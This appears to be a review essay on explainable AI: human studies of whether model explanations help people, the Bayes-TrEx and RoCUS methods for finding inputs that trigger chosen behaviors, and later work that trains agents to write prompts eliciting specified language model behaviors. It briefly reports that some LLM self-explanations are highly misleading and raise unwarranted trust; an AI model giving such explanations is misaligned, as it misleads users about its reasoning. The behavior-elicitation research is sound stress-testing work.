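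Zhou and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They reply that human effort is necessary because generalizing from a few examples works so badly, though software could suggest candidate rules. A later method, *CFIRE* (2025), combines explanations of single predictions into general rules. Zhou's group also suspects that attributions to single words can't capture how words interact, and thinks it is useful to know how incomplete one's understanding is.

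The researchers expect a trade-off between correctness and understandability. Describing the model through concepts such as word sentiment makes it easier to understand but loses detail, so a developer has to choose a compromise.

### Tests with people

Earlier studies had tested whether explanations help people perform a task, mostly with negative results. Zhou and colleagues object that such studies can't easily show why an explanation failed, and suggest that people may have misunderstood it. But only a study with people can show whether better rules or more correct attributions lead to better understanding.

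In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out that the part of a rationale model that selects words could make the prediction itself and encode it in the selection, for example by selecting one word for "positive" and two for "negative". When they replaced a word with a synonym, the selected words changed in roughly 30% of cases. In a small study, graduate students who tried to match selections to sentences got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

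In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between an explanation's correctness and people's understanding with 200 participants. Participants saw a wiggly curve with a highlighted region and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign it to class A or B. The answer depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve was a peak or a valley. When the highlight covered exactly that stretch, participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% overlap and 53% at 55% overlap.

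Correctness therefore mattered, but even with perfect highlights, many participants stayed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern. The artificial task kept prior knowledge from affecting the comparison, but the results may understate how well people do with familiar material.

Language models can explain their answers in words, which should be easier to understand than a heat map. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanation of its first answer raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that such explanations substantially improve predictions of a model's behavior, although 5%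 to 15% of the explanations are highly misleading.

Many researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which makes these studies cheaper but less conclusive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language models can bypass the explanations. In Hong and Roth's study, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time.

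Explanations could also help people decide when to trust a model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict students' grades or adults' incomes with advice from GPT-4o. Adding an explanation didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate. People followed the advice more often if it came with a neutrally worded explanation, even when the advice was wrong.

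Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati found something similar in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using exam problems too hard for most participants to solve. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 75% and 58%. Giving arguments both for and against it led to 68% and 47%, and was the only format that clearly increased acceptance of right answers while reducing acceptance of wrong ones. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

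Reviews of many studies have found similar results. In a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that explanations had no benefit over showing people the AI's prediction alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that explanations add little, and that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains.

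Some studies, however, found that explanations help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), explanations helped non-experts identify defective electronic products more precisely without slowing them down. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, a language model's explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. People also overcame the AI's mistakes in 47.5% of cases, up from 27.5%. One likely reason is that people can check these explanations by looking at the highlighted part of a product or rereading the question, but can't check a forecast of a stranger's income.

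## Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS: finding inputs that produce a chosen behavior

The studies so far start from an input, usually from the test set, and explain the model's prediction for it. Zhou objects that a test set may contain few examples of the behavior a developer most wants to study. For example, an accurate classifier makes few confident mistakes and rarely gives two classes equal probability. Zhou warned in the MIT News article *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors* that a model's confident mistakes "might fly under the radar for a long time" because people trust a confident model.

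*BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts from the behavior instead. The user chooses a behavior, such as near-certainty about a wrong class, and the method, Bayes-TrEx, searches for inputs that produce it.

### Level sets and realistic images

The Bayes-TrEx paper's introductory example is a classifier that tells corgis from loaves of bread. The images it assigns a given confidence, such as 50% corgi and 50% bread, form a level set. Any image can be moved into this set by altering its pixels until the classifier assigns it that confidence, but the result is usually unrealistic and reveals little about how the classifier behaves on ordinary photographs. Bayes-TrEx looks for images that are in the level set and likely to occur.

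If p(x) is the probability of an image x, f(x) is the classifier's confidence and p is the target, the method should draw images from the posterior distribution

p(x | f(x) = p) ∝ p(x) × P(f(x) = p | x)

The last factor is 1 for images in the level set and 0 for all others, which makes direct sampling infeasible. Images with a confidence of exactly 50% make up a tiny, possibly zero, share of all images, so a search that starts elsewhere finds a probability of zero in every direction and has nothing to guide it toward the level set.

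Booth and colleagues solve this by widening the level set. They add imaginary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the confidence and require the noisy value u to equal the target. For a single class, this gives

p(x | u = p) ∝ p(x) × exp( −(f(x) − p)² / 2σ² )

They set σ to 0.05. With a target of 1, equally likely images then have these relative weights:

| Confidence | Relative weight |
|---|---|
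| 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.85 | 0.011 |
| 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

A smaller σ brings the samples closer to the exact target but makes the search harder. A very large σ simply returns ordinary images.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo and image generators

The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample from a distribution when one can compute only relative weights. In its simplest form, it starts from a random input and proposes a small change, such as moving an object. The chain moves to the changed input if its weight is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old, staying where it is if it doesn't move. For example, if two images are equally likely, the chain accepts a proposed move from 0.95 to 0.85 confidence about 2% of the time. In the long run, the chain visits inputs in proportion to their weights.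 Because successive samples resemble each other, 500 of them carry less information than 500 independent ones.

The method also needs p(x). For CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders, Booth and colleagues wrote rules for placing the objects. Such rules are hard to write for MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), so they trained image generators, networks that turn a few random numbers into an image like those in the training data. The chain then changes the random numbers instead of the pixels.

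Bayes-TrEx used two kinds of image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to generate images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images and reconstruct them, and its images tend to be blurrier. The GAN's images were closer to real MNIST images, scoring 11.8 on a standard measure of distance, compared with 72.3 for the VAE's.

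### Confident errors

To find confident errors without labeling anything, Booth and colleagues leave one class out of p(x), so any confident prediction of that class must be wrong. In a CLEVR scene of cylinders and cubes, for example, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. A saliency map highlighted a small red cylinder, and removing that cylinder cut the confidence to 0.1%.

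Removing objects from the scene is the convincing part of this analysis, because saliency maps are so unreliable. The 2020 preprint of *Bayes-TrEx* includes a scene where the map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either one left the prediction unchanged. The cause was a gray cone that the map barely highlighted. Removing an object from a rendered scene leaves another ordinary scene, so this test avoids the unnatural fragments that come from deleting words.

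For the digits, the researchers trained a GAN on nine classes and searched for generated images that the classifier confidently labeled as the tenth. It labeled some thin 8s as 1s, and certain styles of 6 and 9 as 4s. For the clothes, it often labeled chunky shoes as bags. These may not all be errors, since a GAN that has never seen a 1 may still draw an 8 so thin that a person would read it as a 1.

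The search sometimes failed. According to the appendix, it did not succeed for trousers. In scenes without cylinders, the average confidence that there were two cylinders was only 0.545, although some samples exceeded 0.9.

The test sets contained fewer useful examples. Among 15,000 CLEVR test images, Booth and colleagues found 28 confident errors in the four categories they checked, and none involved two cylinders. The MNIST classifier's confident predictions differed from the labels on 84 of 10,000 test images, but after relabeling these by hand, the researchers judged 60 of the labels to be wrong. They also judged the labels wrong for 42 of 93 such images sampled from Fashion-MNIST. These counts depend on the researchers' own reading of small, messy images.

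They also tested classes that the classifier had never seen. When they replaced the cubes in CLEVR with cones, they found scenes where the classifier was over 98% confident that there was a cube. A clothing classifier trained on only five classes, which didn't include bags, confidently labeled various bags as sandals, shirts or ankle boots. Booth and colleagues point out that no bags were mistaken for ankle boots in the test-set results. That comparison is probably unfair, because those results seem to come from a classifier that had seen bags in training.

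### Ambiguous images

For 38 of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, Bayes-TrEx found images that the classifier rated about equally likely to be either digit. The test set had only 12 images with a confidence between 40% and 60% for two digits, and they covered 10 pairs. For Fashion-MNIST, Bayes-TrEx found ambiguous images for 28 pairs, while the test set had them for 12.

These successes relied on the blurrier generator. The search rarely found ambiguous images with the GAN, either because the GAN made the search too difficult or because the classifier was seldom undecided about sharp images. To find out which, the researchers trained a new classifier to split its confidence equally between two digits, so that every 0 was half 0 and half 1, every 1 was half 1 and half 2, and so on. The search with the same GAN then succeeded for all ten pairs, so the researchers concluded that the original classifier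 was seldom undecided about sharp images.

The control rules out a general failure of the search, but it was an easy test because ambiguous images made up whole classes for the new classifier. For the ordinary classifier, they may lie in narrow regions that a chain could miss. The test set supports the conclusion better, since only 12 of its 10,000 real digits were ambiguous. But their rarity also weakens the comparison of 38 pairs with 10, because many of the extra pairs may show how the classifier treats blurry images that it would seldom receive.

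### The claim about domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is meant to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another. Booth and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on labeled photographs of house numbers, and an adapted classifier on the same photographs plus unlabeled MNIST digits. The adapted classifier identified 71% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 61% for the baseline.

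They then used Bayes-TrEx to generate images that each model classified with near-certainty, and labeled ten per predicted digit by hand. On these images, the adapted model was right 72% of the time and the baseline 80%. They took this as a sign that adaptation had made the model more overconfident.

The evidence for that is weak. With 100 images per model, the 8-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, and that assumes the images are independent, which images from a Markov chain aren't. Most of the gap also comes from one digit. The adapted model was wrong on all ten images it classified as 1, while the baseline was right on six of its ten. On the other nine digits, the adapted model got 72 out of 90 right and the baseline got 74. Taking ten images for every predicted digit also ignores how often each model predicts each digit.

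The images suggest a specific fault in the adapted model, which confidently classified 0s as 1s. They also suggest that both models were overconfident, since even the baseline was wrong on a fifth of the images it classified with near certainty. MNIST has labels, so one could check both findings by counting the errors among each model's confident predictions on real digits.

### From images to robots

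*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to robot controllers, the programs that decide how a robot moves. The inputs are tasks, such as a layout of obstacles, and the behavior is a number computed from the robot's path, such as its length, jerkiness or distance from obstacles. As with images, likely situations matter more than extreme ones. A company that runs self-driving cars only in New York City would learn more from a small swerve when a pedestrian steps toward the car than from a larger one around farm animals at 60 miles per hour.

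RoCUS has two modes. Matching mode looks for a specific value, such as a commute of one hour, and widens the target with Gaussian noise as Bayes-TrEx does. Maximal mode looks for values as high as possible. It first expresses the behavior b as a number of standard deviations from its mean, b₀, and then converts this to

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−b₀))

An average run has β = 0.5, and a run two standard deviations above average has β = 0.88. The target is 1, which no run can quite reach. To find low values of b, the user reverses its sign.

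The user sets σ indirectly through α, which is roughly the share of ordinary runs that should count as close to the target. In matching mode, RoCUS chooses σ so that a share α of ordinary runs (a tenth, if α = 0.1) falls within √3σ of the target, because a uniform distribution with standard deviation σ extends √3σ to either side of its center. A lower α gives more striking but less typical examples. α works the same whether the user measures in meters or centimeters.

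### A navigator that kept to the left

In the first test, a simulated robot had to cross an arena from one corner to the opposite one. One of its controllers was a neural network trained to copy example paths, a method called imitation learning. Zhou and colleagues searched for obstacle layouts where the robot stayed close to the straight line between the corners.

In these layouts, the network mostly took paths to the left of the line and passed very close to obstacles. The left bias appeared again whenever the researchers restarted the search. The network's design treats both sides alike, so they attribute the bias to chance in the data or the training. They trace the closeness to the example paths, which they had smoothed until many ran tightly around corners. Passing this close could cause collisions if a real robot's movements or sensors were slightly inaccurate.

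Both explanations are plausible, but Zhou and colleagues don't report retraining the network on different paths to confirm them. The search also had less effect on this controller, lowering its average deviation from the straight line by 20%, from 0.378 to 0.301, compared with about two-thirds for each of the two controllers that weren't neural networks.

### Repairing an arm controller

The second test used a simulated arm with seven joints, mounted on a table with a T-shaped divider. The arm had to reach targets under the divider on either side. One controller used a formula that bends the hand's path around obstacles and is mathematically guaranteed to bring the hand to its target. This controller succeeded every time when the researchers simulated the hand alone, but less than 15% of the time with the whole arm.

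They used RoCUS to find the targets where the hand ended up closest to its goal, and all of them were on the left. Because of the way the arm bends, its forearm or elbow was more likely to catch on the divider when it reached to the right, and the formula didn't include either one. The researchers had extended the divider's edges by 10 cm in the controller's calculations to leave room for the hand. They increased this to 20 cm, which also kept the rest of the arm farther away. A new search then found good targets on both sides. They report a drastic improvement in the success rate but give no figure.

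This is the most practical result in the two papers, though a simpler method might have produced it. Unless the success rate was far below 15%, a few hundred random targets would have included dozens of successes, and plotting them would probably have shown the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues did use one of the navigation controllers to compare RoCUS with running many random tasks and keeping the most extreme ones. Keeping a large share of the runs blurred the pattern, while keeping a small share left only near-identical extremes. They also consider it wasteful to discard most of the runs, but RoCUS needs many runs too. Each search took 10,000 steps and one to three hours, and they discarded the first half of the samples. RoCUS should help most with behaviors too rare to turn up in a random sample.

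### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret because the behavior may not exist, the chain may have missed it, or the generator may be unable to produce images that trigger it. If a generator never produces the timestamp from the X-ray example, no search with that generator can reveal that the timestamp causes errors. Booth and colleagues warn that people may place too much trust in a model when Bayes-TrEx finds no bad examples.

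A successful search leaves a similar gap, because the method doesn't measure how much of the level set its samples cover. The researchers decided when to stop based on their judgment and the amount of computing required. The method is also hard to scale. The digit and clothing generators built each image from just five random numbers. Detailed photographs need far more, and the researchers call sampling in spaces with many dimensions an open problem.

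### Later searches for chosen behaviors

Researchers can now use large pretrained image generators. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) avoids the computation needed to train a new GAN for every classifier by using text-to-image diffusion models, which can produce detailed scenes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) also has an AI agent run the experiments. The agent can retrieve the real images that give a classifier its highest confidence, generate new ones from a written description, and edit an image to see how the confidence changes.

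In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write prompts that make another produce a specified behavior. The training rewarded prompts that worked, read like natural text and differed from one another. When these goals have equal weight, the ideal solution is the posterior distribution of prompts given the behavior, so the preference for natural text corresponds to the preference for realistic images in Bayes-TrEx. In practice, the prompts tended to converge on a single strategy, so the researchers had to add training rounds that penalized strategies already found.

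In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured coverage, which Booth and colleagues could not. They sampled a small language model's responses to 20 prompts, 50 million per prompt, and automatically flagged those with features such as swearing or Chinese characters. This gave them genuine examples of behaviors as rare as one response in 100,000. They could then check how well a search method covered these examples and whether its own were realistic.

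No method produced accurate results from few model runs. Writing special instructions for the model took relatively few runs, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000, when they were still far from the true distribution. Training the model on genuine examples worked better, but only after about a million runs, most of them used to find the examples. On one task, a third technique, which alters the model's internal activity, produced gibberish containing a swear word, much like the altered image that counts as half corgi and half bread. All the methods did worse on two more complex behaviors, one of which was falsely claiming to have a body.
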